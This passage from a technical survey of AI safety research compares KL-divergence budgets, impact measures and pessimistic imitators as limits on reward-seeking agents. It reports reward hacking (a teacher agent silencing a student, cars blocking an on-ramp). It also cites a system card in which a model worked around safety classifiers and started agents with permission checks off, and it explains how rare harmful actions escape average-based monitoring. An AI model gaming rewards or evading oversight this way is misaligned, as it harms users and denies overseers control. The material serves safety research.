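To find out whether the few large differences were responsible for the better answers, Meng and colleagues swapped tokens between models. One model wrote the answer, and a program checked the divergence before each token. Wherever it exceeded a threshold, the program drew the next token from the other model and then let the first model continue. The table gives the results for AIME 2024, leaving out swaps where both models chose the same token:

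| Model writing the answer | Source of the swapped tokens | Swaps per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Reference policy | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Reference policy | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Reference policy | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of the tokens was enough to give the reference policy the trained model's accuracy, or to take that accuracy away from the trained model. On the 2025 competition, 13 swaps per answer raised the reference policy's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly higher than SimpleRL's own score. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps allowed, and even the first few had a measurable effect.

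Training mostly promoted tokens that were already plausible under the reference policy. At positions with a large difference, the trained model's most likely token was among the reference policy's top three more than 80% of the time for DAPO and more than 90% for SimpleRL. Only about 5% of DAPO's most likely tokens at these positions had a probability below 0.01 under the reference policy. Important changes can therefore consist of choices that the reference policy already makes sometimes.

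Changing a few tokens can still produce a large total divergence. Making a token certain when the reference policy gives it a 10% chance adds 2.3 nats, so 38 such tokens would add about 87 nats. The experiment is better evidence against relying on an average per token, which hides how unevenly a change is spread, than against a strict budget for the whole text. Meng and colleagues also prove a limit on the divergence that remains after swapping. If the program swaps wherever the KL divergence exceeds $\varepsilon$, the mixed text diverges from the model supplying the swapped tokens by at most $\varepsilon$ times the average number of unswapped tokens. With $\varepsilon=0.01$ and 950 unswapped tokens, the limit is 9.5 nats, so the accuracy results are better evidence than the theorem that the remaining differences matter little.

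The study measured mathematical reasoning, so it shows that sparse changes can matter, but not that they do harm. One finding also supports the case for penalising changes in wording, because it shows that a developer can't always tell by reading which word choices are harmless. Most tokens that the program swapped in from the reference policy were sensible in context, and some would have seemed interchangeable with the originals to a human reader, but they still made the reasoning go wrong.

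### Rare prompts and averages

Averaging over prompts can hide a large change even when the developer adds up every token. The average divergence is

$$\bar\kappa=\sum_x w(x)\,\kappa(x)$$

where $w(x)$ is the share of prompts of type $x$ and $\kappa(x)$ is the divergence of the whole reply to them. A change of 10 nats on one prompt in 10,000 adds only 0.001 nats to the average, even though 10 nats can make a very rare action certain on that prompt.

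The developer may not detect even the 0.001 contribution. A random sample of 1,000 prompts has a 90% chance of containing no example of the rare prompt, and the estimated contribution would then be zero. The developer would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of including at least one example, so they could easily miss a rare instruction that makes the agent delete backups. The filter that Siu and colleagues used on steering settings was also an average over ordinary instructions.

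A change causes more deletions overall when it is spread evenly across prompts than when it is concentrated on a few. With an average budget of 0.1 nats, the agent could raise its deletion rate from 5% to 17% on every prompt. If it instead deleted backups every time on one prompt in 30 and behaved normally on the rest, the same budget would raise the overall rate to only about 8%. Concentration is more dangerous when the stakes vary, for example if the rare prompts come from the one customer whose backups are irreplaceable.

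Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that internal monitoring of individual completions caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, and occasionally starting other agents with permission checks switched off. This happened in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The card doesn't express the behaviour as a divergence from a reference policy, but if each case added 10 nats, together they would raise the average by less than 0.001 nats.

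A budget that limits average divergence dilutes rare harm, and so does a test that averages an impact score over many runs. A KL penalty in training has a separate optimum for each prompt, so in theory it restrains the agent as strongly on a rare prompt as on a common one. In practice, the rare prompt may never appear in training.

### Impact measures on the same cases

There is little direct evidence on how impact measures would perform here, so the comparison has to rely mainly on calculation. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) notes that research on language-model agents has mostly examined side effects during testing, for example by having another model imitate the tools so that risky actions do no damage. Other systems work while the agent is running and block actions that are hard to reverse.

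Suppose attainable utility preservation (AUP) uses two auxiliary goals for the server, to have 100 GB free and to open last month's accounts. The backups hold the only copy of the accounts. As in the corridor example, each goal is worth 1 once achieved and 10% less for every step still needed. If the agent does nothing, each goal is still one step away, so both are worth 0.9.

Writing a greeting leaves both values at 0.9, so the penalty is zero. Clearing the caches raises the first value to 1, for a penalty of $0.1\lambda/1.8$, or about $0.06\lambda$. Deleting the backups also frees the space but reduces the second value to 0, for a penalty of $1\lambda/1.8$, or about $0.56\lambda$. AUP ranks the three actions correctly regardless of how often a reference policy takes them, but this requires the designer to describe the server in suitable terms. If an auxiliary goal required a report with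 one exact wording, the greeting could incur a penalty.

AUP does worse when a change is beneficial. Suppose another program is about to overwrite the backups and the agent can stop it. If the agent does nothing, the accounts are lost and the two goals are worth 0.9 and 0. If it steps in, both are worth 0.9. The penalty for saving the backups is $(0.9/0.9)\lambda = 1.0\lambda$, nearly twice the penalty for deleting them. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledged this drawback of penalising gains as well as losses. If AUP counted only losses, saving the backups would incur no penalty and deleting them would incur $0.5\lambda$, but that version of AUP failed Turner and colleagues' off-switch test. A KL penalty penalises the rescue less heavily if the reference policy already attempts it. If that policy steps in half the time, always doing so incurs a penalty of 0.69 nats.

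The other weakness is that harm adds nothing to the penalty if it affects no auxiliary goal. Without the goal about the accounts, clearing the caches and deleting the backups would both incur a penalty of $0.11\lambda$. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, which builds on AUP, relies on the idea that an action with large effects on many auxiliary goals probably has a large effect on the true goal. Even if that is right, an action with no effect on the auxiliary goals may still have a large effect on the true one.

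For example, if the agent emails the company's passwords to an outsider, every file stays where it was and the agent can still do everything it could before. AUP gives a penalty of zero with the two goals above, and adding more goals of the same kind would not help. *Seen Is Set in Stone* (2026) points out a similar gap in recent tests of agents' side effects, which focus on actions that change something and treat reading as at most a wasted step. It studies tasks in which reading something can permanently remove an option the agent needs later. AUP could detect that loss if it had a suitable goal and an accurate model of the environment, but a measure that only checked for altered files would miss it.

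Impact measures can also miss effects that come too late, as with the vase dropped from a tall building. Turner and colleagues' version of AUP looks nine steps ahead, and if the agent schedules the backups for deletion next month, they will still exist at that point. A KL penalty applies when the agent schedules the deletion, and its size depends only on how often the reference policy would have done the same.

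The table assumes that the reference policy leaks passwords in 1% of runs and schedules a delayed deletion in another 1%. The AUP penalties use the same two auxiliary goals throughout.

| Change in the agent's behaviour | Effect | KL divergence (nats) | AUP penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always opens with a greeting | harmless | 6.9 | 0 |
| Always writes "removed" on 100 lines | harmless | 69 | 0 |
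| Always clears caches, never deletes backups | beneficial | 0.05 | $0.06\lambda$ |
| Always stops another program from overwriting the backups | beneficial | 0.69 | $1.0\lambda$ |
| Always deletes the backups | harmful | 3.0 | $0.56\lambda$ |
| Always emails passwords to an outsider | harmful | 4.6 | 0 |
| Always schedules the backups for deletion next month | harmful | 4.6 | 0 |
| Deletes the backups on one prompt in 10,000, after a 10-nat change there | harmful | 0.001 on average | $0.56\lambda$ in those runs, $0.00006\lambda$ on average |

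## When the reference policy cannot be trusted

The earlier bounds on harm assumed that the developer knows exactly what a safe reference policy would do. In practice, nobody can specify exactly what a careful administrator would do next, so developers train a network to imitate people's text or recorded actions and measure divergence from that network. Cohen and colleagues argue that a KL limit relative to such a network can fail even if the people it imitates never do anything harmful. Below, "the trusted policy" means the people's own behaviour, and "the imitator" means the network trained on it.

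### The missing triangle inequality

KL divergence does not satisfy the triangle inequality, so a new policy can be close to a good imitation of a trusted policy but far from the trusted policy itself. Cohen and colleagues show this with coins. The trusted policy is a coin that always lands tails, and the imitator is a coin that lands heads 1% of the time. The imitation is good by the usual standard, since $\mathrm{KL}(\text{trusted}\,\|\,\text{imitator})=-\ln 0.99$, or about 0.01 nats. If the new policy is a copy of the imitator, its divergence from the imitator is zero, but its divergence from the trusted policy is infinite, because it sometimes lands heads and the trusted policy never does.

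The problem comes from the order of the two distributions in the KL divergence. Training an imitator to predict people's behaviour minimises a divergence whose first argument is the trusted policy. As with the steering budgets, that order barely penalises the imitator for giving some probability to things people never do. A KL penalty in RLHF has the new policy as its first argument and measures it against the imitator, including the imitator's errors.

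Suppose the administrator of the company server never deletes backups, but the imitator does so in 1% of runs. If the agent may diverge from the imitator by up to 0.1 nats, it can delete backups in up to 8.1% of runs. If divergence were measured from the administrator instead, any finite budget would rule out deleting them.

### Exploiting an imitator's uncertainty

The coin example alone might not be worrying, because a better imitator would make smaller errors. But the main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns errors that remain even in an ideal Bayesian imitator. This imitator starts with many candidate models of the people it observes, gives each a prior weight, and adjusts the weights by how well each model predicted the recorded actions. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. The candidates include every model that a computer program can express. A program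 of $\ell$ bits starts with weight $2^{-\ell}$, so simpler models start with more weight. Nobody could run such an imitator, but it is a standard idealisation of careful prediction.

Suppose the records cover years of the administrator's work, and the company then moves to a new storage system for the first time. The theorem rests on the following argument:

1. Take any candidate model A. Build a model B that copies A until the company first changes its storage system, and from then on pursues the proxy reward almost as well as possible.
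2. B's program is A's program plus some code to recognise the event, calculate the reward and search for a high-scoring policy. If that code takes $\Delta$ bits, B's prior weight is at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times A's.
3. Until the event happens, A and B make identical predictions, so the data cannot change the ratio of their weights.
4. The same construction works for every candidate A. When the event happens, models like B therefore hold at least $2^{-\Delta}$ of the total weight.
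5. The imitator $\xi$ therefore gives every sequence of actions at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability that the reward-seeking policy $\pi^*$ gives it.

Taking logarithms gives

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\xi)\;\le\;\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

$K$ is the length of the shortest program that computes something, $U$ is the proxy reward, $E$ is the event and $h$ is the history so far. The policy $\pi^*$ earns more than $v$, which can be any value below the best possible. The term with $v$ appears because the search needs a stopping condition, and it is the hardest term to interpret. The constant $d$ covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few "if" statements. The printed theorem has $\Delta/\ln 2$, which makes the limit about twice as loose, but the proof supports the tighter limit above.

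If the extra code took only 20 bits, which is far too few for a real program but makes the arithmetic easy, the reward-seeking policy would diverge by at most 13.9 nats over the rest of the agent's life. The first few unusual actions add a lot to the divergence, but they are also evidence for models like B. The imitator therefore assigns higher probability to similar actions, and later ones add little. The agent can also behave exactly like the imitator until something unprecedented happens, and so save all of its permitted divergence for that moment.

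The theorem shows that such a policy fits within the budget. It doesn't show that training would find the policy or that the policy is harmful. Cohen and colleagues assume that near-maximal reward is dangerous, for example because an agent could secure it permanently only by taking control of whatever calculates the reward and keeping people from intervening.

Another doubt is that program length ignores running time. An exhaustive search for the best policy has a short program, but no real network could run one before each action, so a trained imitator might give such behaviour much less probability than the theorem suggests. Cohen and colleagues accept that the ideal imitator is unrealistic, but reply that it represents extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, so its failure is a reason to worry about real systems as they become more careful and open-minded.

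Work on sycophancy supports the general point that training changes behaviour more where the reference policy is uncertain. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) shows that, under a KL penalty, the change in the probability of a yes-or-no behaviour scales with $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability under the reference policy. The change is close to zero when the reference policy is confident, although a large enough reward can still overcome this. A reference policy that imitates carefully has little reason to be confident in an unfamiliar situation, so training can change behaviour more there.

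The people's records may also contain a little of the unwanted behaviour. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) cites a finding that supervised fine-tuning on data with about 1% reward-hacking examples primes a model to hack its reward in later reinforcement learning.

### Why more data helps so slowly

In familiar situations, more data does increase the divergence caused by a harmful action. Suppose an imitator has a uniform prior over deletion rates and is trained on $n$ runs without a deletion. Its probability of a deletion in the next run is then $1/(n+2)$. A policy that makes that deletion certain diverges from the imitator by 9.2 nats after 10,000 runs and 13.8 nats after a million, so even here a hundred times as much data adds only 4.6 nats.

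In unprecedented situations, the bound has no term for the amount of data. More data helps only because simple events gradually stop being unprecedented. The events that are still unprecedented take longer to describe, so $K(E)$ is larger. To illustrate this, Cohen and colleagues suggest comparing the simplest new thing that happened to you in the last month with the simplest new thing that happened in the second month of your life.

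They prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity, including the logarithm of the amount of data and the logarithm of that logarithm. The proof uses the arrival of a time step as the event. Reaching step $T$ is always unprecedented, and some enormous numbers, such as $10^{100}$, have very short descriptions. However long the records are, a later step with a short description always exists.

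That step may come long after the agent is retired, so the proof has little bearing on any particular deployment. The practical case depends more on how often new situations arise. Cohen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

### Total variation distance

Cohen and colleagues argue that total variation distance would be a much worse measure than KL divergence, even if the reference policy were the trusted policy itself. Raising an event's probability to 10% requires a total variation distance of about 0.1, whether its probability under the reference policy was one in a million or one in a billion. The same change requires 1.1 nats of KL divergence in the first case and 1.7 in the second, and if the event was impossible under the reference policy, no finite KL budget allows it.

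Total variation distance counts added probability the same whether the action was rare or common, so an agent with a total variation budget does best by moving as much probability as it can to whatever earns the most proxy reward. Cohen and colleagues prove that only actions that maximise the proxy reward become more likely. If wiping the server scored best, a budget of 0.1 would let the agent wipe it in 10% of runs, although the administrator never would.

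### The experiment with Mixtral

Cohen and colleagues tested part of their argument in the teacher experiment mentioned earlier, in which an agent learned to give empty replies. Mixtral-8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, played the student and served as the reference policy for the teacher. Another network scored how positive each of the student's replies sounded, from 0 to 1, and this score was the teacher's reward. Each chat was 256 tokens long.

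A constant penalty per token was hard to tune. It was either too weak to matter once the agent had found a high-scoring strategy, or so strong that the agent never learned one. Cohen and colleagues therefore built a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats for the whole chat into the network.

An empty reply from the student counts as neutral and earns 0.5, so a teacher who silences the student gets a steady reward. With a budget of 20 nats, the agent used much of it in the first few replies to silence the student, then kept the student silent with little further divergence, much like the policy in the proof. It also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more empty replies into the chat. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the change of spacing, and the agent was only moderately successful at keeping the chat silent.

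GPT-3.5-turbo, acting as judge, chose the original model's transcripts over the 10-nat agent's in 85% of comparisons and over the 20-nat agent's in 89%. It chose the 10-nat agent's transcripts over the 20-nat agent's in 82%.

A divergence of 10 nats is enough to make certain a behaviour that has a one-in-22,000 chance under the reference policy. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing in reply to remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you". They conclude that the agent, though within 10 nats of Mixtral, was probably more than 10 nats from the process that produced the training text. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the training text, which may also contain broken or truncated transcripts.

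The experiment was small, with three training runs at 20 nats and four at 10, one of which Cohen and colleagues discarded because its agent earned much less reward than the others. It shows that an agent can, with little divergence, push a real imitator into simple behaviour that people would rarely show. It does not test the claim that near-optimal policies are simple in general, since silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward. Cohen and colleagues considered the systems of the time too weak to show the full failure, and agents have become far more capable since then.

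### An imitator that asks for help

The proposed remedy is to use a different kind of imitator as the reference policy. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, described one that keeps a list of the most plausible models of the people it observes. For each action, it uses the lowest probability that any model on the list gives. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remaining probability to ask a person what to do. With two models on the list, the server example might look like this:

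| Action | Model A | Model B | Pessimistic imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear caches | 95% | 90% | 90% |
| Archive old logs | 5% | 4% | 4% |
| Delete backups | 0% | 6% | 0% |
| Ask the administrator | – | – | 6% |

An ordinary Bayesian imitator that weights the two models equally would delete backups 3% of the time. The pessimistic imitator never deletes them, so any policy with a finite divergence from it never does either.

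This repairs the problem with the coins. If the list includes the true model of the people, the pessimistic imitator $\nu$ never gives an action more probability than they do. A smaller reference probability means a larger log ratio, so

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\nu)\;\ge\;\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\text{trusted})$$

A budget measured from the pessimistic imitator is therefore at least as strict as the same budget measured from the people it imitates. A parameter $\alpha$ determines how long the list of models is. A model stays on the list if its weight is at least $\alpha$ times the combined weight of itself and every model ranked above it. If the true model starts with weight $w$, it stays on the list forever with probability at least $1-\alpha/w$.

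The first drawback is that requests for help take people's time. When the models disagree, each action's minimum probability across them may be near zero, and the imitator can do nothing without asking. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that requests become rarer, in the sense that the cubes of the asking probabilities have a finite expected sum over infinite time. They also simulated a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three fussy clients, with about half a million possible models of the travel agent's taste. The imitator asked for help in about 487 of 32,768 steps, which was 4% of the steps on which a client needed a recommendation. No client quit in any of the 20 runs.

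The proven limit is far weaker than that result. If all the models start with equal weight, the limit on the sum of cubes in this simulation is around $10^{50}$, which is too large to guarantee anything about a run of 32,768 steps.

The guarantee also requires that the true model of the people be among the candidates, which is rarely realistic, and that someone choose $\alpha$ without knowing $w$. Nobody knows how to compute a good approximation for large models. Cohen and colleagues suggest that an ensemble of models might be a start, but hesitate to endorse one where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that it covers every relevant possibility.

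Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that without some assumption about the mentor, any algorithm either asks the mentor for help constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's policy belongs to a class that an algorithm could learn when mistakes are harmless, their method's rate of asking approaches zero over time, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) builds on the same model. It requires the total loss to approach zero as the time horizon grows, because a catastrophe at any step is permanent. This is stricter than the usual target in learning theory, which lets the total loss grow as long as the average loss per step shrinks.

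### Consensus and other kinds of pessimism

*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a more practical relative of the pessimistic imitator. The method uses several models, of which at least $s$ are safe, and does not require identifying the safe ones. It draws an output from a randomly chosen model. The probability of accepting that output is the average of the $s$ lowest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all their probabilities. With $s=2$, if one of three models gives a plan a probability of 20% and the other two each give it 0.01%, the method accepts the plan only 0.15% of the times it is drawn. After $R$ rejections, the method gives no answer. The chance of a harmful output is at most $R$ times the average chance for the $s$ safest models.

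In a small test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and with four rounds it always returned a picture. Long texts are harder because two safe models may rarely give similar probabilities to the same long reply. Kalai and colleagues warn that this overlap may shrink exponentially with length.

Several imitators trained on the same administrator's records would all be uncertain about the same new situations, so their agreement in those situations would be weak evidence of safety.

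Some researchers apply pessimism to preferences or rewards instead. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (Barla, Nevali and colleagues, 2026) trains several policies on separate parts of the comparison data and combines them in a way that favours what they agree on. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trains the reward model to give cautious scores. With that model, a policy trained without a KL penalty won 40.8% of comparisons at a divergence of 114, while one trained with a penalty won 36.0% at a divergence of 11.6. Caution about rewards can therefore reduce the need to stay close to a reference policy, but only for errors that the reward model's data can reveal.

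In online replies to Cohen and colleagues, one reader objected that imitation stops being useful once an AI has to do something people cannot. People can recognise a won chess game or a cure for malaria even when they would never have thought of the steps, so rewards may extend to new situations better than examples of behaviour do. Another reader replied that rewards also become unreliable far from past experience. Cohen and colleagues concede that staying close to human behaviour could limit what a superhuman system achieves, but they hope for decent superhuman performance without catastrophe.

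Another suggestion was to check whether behaviour looks normal in a high-level summary as well as token by token. A teacher who never speaks might stand out more in a summary, though nobody in the discussion had tested this.

### Reference policies that move

Some training programs, including ProRL, replace the reference policy during training. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025), a report from NVIDIA, describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model this way in eight consecutive runs with $\beta=0.0001$. As the policy moved away from the reference policy, the KL term came to dominate the loss and learning slowed. When validation scores stopped improving or fell, the developers replaced the reference policy with a recent copy of the policy being trained and restarted the optimiser. After one such reset, scores on programming problems recovered from a sharp fall.

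Each stage then has its own limit, but the sum of these limits does not bound the total divergence from the first reference policy. Suppose each stage allows 0.1 nats, and an event has a one-in-a-million chance under the first reference policy. The worst policy can raise this chance to 1.2% in the first stage, 8.7% in the second, 24% in the third and 44% in the fourth. By the eighth stage it can make the event certain. The eight limits total 0.8 nats, but a single limit measured from the first reference policy would have to be 13.8 nats to allow the same result.

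With a penalty, the calculation is simpler. If every stage reaches its optimum with the same reward, each one multiplies the original probabilities by another factor of $e^{r/\beta}$:

$$\pi_n(y)\;\propto\;\pi_0(y)\,e^{n\,r(y)/\beta}$$

Training for $n$ stages at $\beta$ is therefore equivalent to training once at $\beta/n$. In the server example, four stages at $\beta=1$ would raise backup deletions from 1% to 97%, as does a single stage at $\beta=0.25$. With enough resets, the penalty slows training but doesn't change where it ends.

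Resetting the reference policy is sensible because a fixed one also penalises improvements. *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) gradually teaches a model to reason in another language, and resets the reference policy late in training to match what the model is supposed to do by then. Removing both the reset and the KL penalty lowered performance substantially, but this test cannot separate their effects. According to *Target Policy Optimization*, some iterative versions of GRPO go further and use the current policy as the reference.

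*What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to failures in reinforcement learning, recommends keeping the original reference policy if its purpose is to preserve the original model's abilities. The guide describes runs in which the reward rises steadily while performance on separate tests falls, typically between steps 100 and 300. In these cases, it recommends strengthening the penalty or stopping training earlier.

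A fixed reference policy matters most for behaviour that the reward doesn't affect. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) proves that rewarding only correct answers puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from human language. Supervised fine-tuning limits this drift because its examples come from a fixed source.

Resetting the reference policy would be safer if developers tested each new one for harmful side effects before adopting it. The validation set in *Scaling Up RL* covered mathematics, programming, science, instruction following and a logic puzzle. An agent that had begun to delete backups could have passed all of these tests and become the next reference policy.

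### Predicting the world without the agent

Impact measures with an inaction baseline don't require imitating people, because a designer can exactly specify a policy of doing nothing. However, doing nothing is dangerous in some tasks, such as driving, and the designer still needs a model of what would happen without the agent.

Small errors in the world model used by attainable utility preservation do less damage than small errors in an imitator. If an imitator assigns a one-in-a-million probability to something the administrator would never do, the divergence for doing it falls from infinity to 13.8 nats, which can fit within a generous budget. If the world model assigns the same probability to another program being about to overwrite the backups, attainable utility preservation averages over this possibility, so the penalty for deleting the backups stays almost exactly at the $0.56\lambda$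 calculated earlier.

Large errors in the model can lower the penalty for a harmful action. If the model wrongly predicts with certainty that the other program will overwrite the backups, it also predicts that the accounts will be lost whatever the agent does, and the penalty for deleting them falls to $0.11\lambda$. In an unprecedented situation, the model may be badly wrong about many actions, and an agent that searches hard for reward will tend to find those actions.

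A company can test the model by switching the agent off for a while and comparing the results with the model's prediction. This gets harder the longer the agent has been running. Once staff rely on the agent to free space every night, switching it off causes the server to fill up and stop accepting files, which never happened in the records from before the agent was installed.

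## Measuring divergence over the states a policy reaches

A developer can avoid predicting the world without the agent by comparing the states that the agent's policy reaches with those that a reference policy reaches. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan take this approach in *Correlated Proxies*. In one of their examples, a program sets insulin doses for a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, using a proxy reward that puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. A policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range.

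The occupancy measure, which is the discounted distribution of the states and actions that a policy visits, captures this difference. If $p_t(s,a)$ is the probability of being in state $s$ and taking action $a$ at step $t$, the occupancy measure is

$$\mu_\pi(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\big(p_0(s,a)+\gamma\,p_1(s,a)+\gamma^2\,p_2(s,a)+\dots\big)$$

If a run continues with probability $\gamma$ after each step and otherwise stops, the occupancy measure is the distribution of the state and action at the stopping point. The average reward under this distribution is the policy's return $J$, expressed per step.

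### Proxies that correlate with the true reward

Designers usually choose a proxy reward with ordinary behaviour in mind, such as normal traffic, where a higher average speed goes with shorter journeys. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore call a reward $\tilde R$ an $r$-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward $R$ is $r>0$ over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. Reward hacking occurs when optimising the proxy produces a policy that earns less true reward than the reference policy. In their traffic simulator, self-driving cars trained to raise the average speed blocked a highway on-ramp, which sped up traffic on the highway but left the cars on the ramp waiting indefinitely.

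Rare side effects can decide whether a reward counts as a proxy at all. Suppose the agent on the company server has three options:

| Action | Share of the reference policy's runs | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear caches | 60% | 1 | 1 |
| Do nothing | 39.99% | 0 | 0 |
| Delete backups | 0.01% | 3 | −10 |

The correlation is 0.97. If the reference policy deleted backups in 1% of runs and did nothing in 39%, the correlation would be −0.02, and the same reward would not be a proxy under this definition. The definition therefore partly requires the reference policy to be safe.

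### The theorem

Write $G$ for the new policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy and $g$ for its gain in proxy reward, each divided by that reward's standard deviation under the reference policy. With $\chi^2$ short for $\chi^2(\mu_\pi\,\|\,\mu_{\mathrm{ref}})$, Laidlaw and colleagues proved that

$$G\;\ge\;\frac{g-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}}{r}$$

The proof rescales the two rewards to $Z$ and $\tilde Z$, which have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Since their correlation is $r$, the difference $\tilde Z-rZ$ has variance $1+r^2-2r^2=1-r^2$. The general chi-squared bound then limits the average of this difference under the new policy to $\sqrt{(1-r^2)\chi^2}$, and rearranging gives the theorem.

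In the server example, a policy that always clears caches gains 0.81 standard deviations of proxy reward at a chi-squared divergence of 0.67. The theorem guarantees that true reward rises by at least 0.62 standard deviations, and it rises by 0.80. A policy that always deletes backups gains 4.9 standard deviations of proxy reward, but its divergence is 9,999, so the theorem guarantees only that true reward falls by no more than 21.8 standard deviations. It falls by 21.1.

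This suggests training on the proxy reward minus $\lambda\sqrt{\chi^2}$, with $\lambda=\sigma_{\tilde R}\sqrt{1-r^2}$, where $\sigma_{\tilde R}$ is the proxy reward's standard deviation under the reference policy, so the penalty can be weaker when the proxy is better.

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, worked out the worst case over all rewards with the same correlation. They found that $G$ is at least

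$$r\,g-\sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2-g^2}$$

For a policy that gains proxy reward, both bounds are positive exactly when $g^2>(1-r^2)\chi^2$, so the newer bound does not show that any more policies are improvements. But it gives a better estimate of the possible loss. With $r=0.4$, $g=1$ and $\chi^2=10$, the older bound allows a loss of 4.7 standard deviations and the newer one 2.3.

Neither bound applies to a policy that reaches a state and action the reference policy never reaches. The correlation gives no information about the true reward there, which could be arbitrarily bad or very good. The guarantee therefore excludes policies that find new solutions as well as those that cause new disasters.

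### Estimating the divergence

Nobody can write down the occupancy measure of a neural network acting in a complicated environment. Laidlaw and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator, a second network that learns to tell the two policies' states and actions apart. Its output $d(s,a)$ minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu_\pi}\big[\ln(1+e^{-d})\big]+\mathbb{E}_{\mu_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\ln(1+e^{d})\big]$$

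At the minimum, $d$ is the log ratio of the two occupancy measures, so averaging $e^{d}-1$ over the new policy's runs gives the chi-squared divergence. The program alternates between training the discriminator and training the policy, and subtracts an amount proportional to $e^{d}$ from the reward at each step.

Large ratios make this unstable. The program therefore clips the penalty at each step and drops the highest and lowest 1% of values when it estimates the divergence. Without clipping, training crashed. Clipping and trimming are a weakness when measuring side effects, because rare disasters produce the largest ratios, and a trimmed average can leave out an event that occurs in fewer than 1% of samples.

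Liu and colleagues also found that, in some environments, policies trained with the original program still visited states and actions that the reference policy never reached. The program updated the discriminator only a few times per round, and training it for longer greatly reduced these visits. They found no such visits in the pandemic and glucose simulators, but could not rule out that the discriminator had missed them. Their bound on the discriminator's error shrinks with the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.

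### The experiments

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties in five settings. Besides traffic and glucose, they used a pandemic simulator in which the policy sets lockdown rules and the proxy reward omits their political cost. They also used RLHF, with a 70-million-parameter reward model as the proxy for an 8-billion-parameter one, and a gridworld in which a robot waters tomatoes and can stand in a sprinkler that makes every tomato look watered. The reference policies for traffic, glucose and the pandemic imitated standard controllers or real strategies.

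The table gives the median true reward over five training runs, at the best penalty strength for each method. Higher is better, and the traffic and glucose figures are in thousands.

| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | RLHF | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL over actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
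| Chi-squared over actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL over states | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| Chi-squared over states | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| KL over states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared over states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| Trained on true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

Every penalty prevented the collapse that occurred without one. In the glucose and pandemic tasks, however, penalising divergence over actions brought no real improvement over the reference policy. Penalising chi-squared divergence over states and actions closed 86% of the gap between the reference policy and training on the true reward in the glucose task, but only 11% in the pandemic task. The traffic results give little support for comparing states rather than actions. Comparing states alone was unreliable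 there, and some runs with the KL version still went badly wrong.

The RLHF comparison covers only KL and chi-squared. When GPT-4o-mini judged the models' answers against the reference policy's, the five chi-squared models won between 52% and 54% of comparisons. The KL models won between 12% and 54%, a wider range because one of them had hacked its reward.

Laidlaw and colleagues chose the best strength for each penalty using the true reward, which a developer would not normally know. The table therefore shows what each penalty can achieve when well tuned.

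### Why penalties on actions failed

These results seem to conflict with the data-processing inequality, by which the summed divergence over actions limits the divergence over outcomes. If a penalty keeps the sum small, the states cannot differ much either. But the KL penalty over actions in these experiments was a discounted average per step:

$$(1-\gamma)\,\mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_t\gamma^t\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

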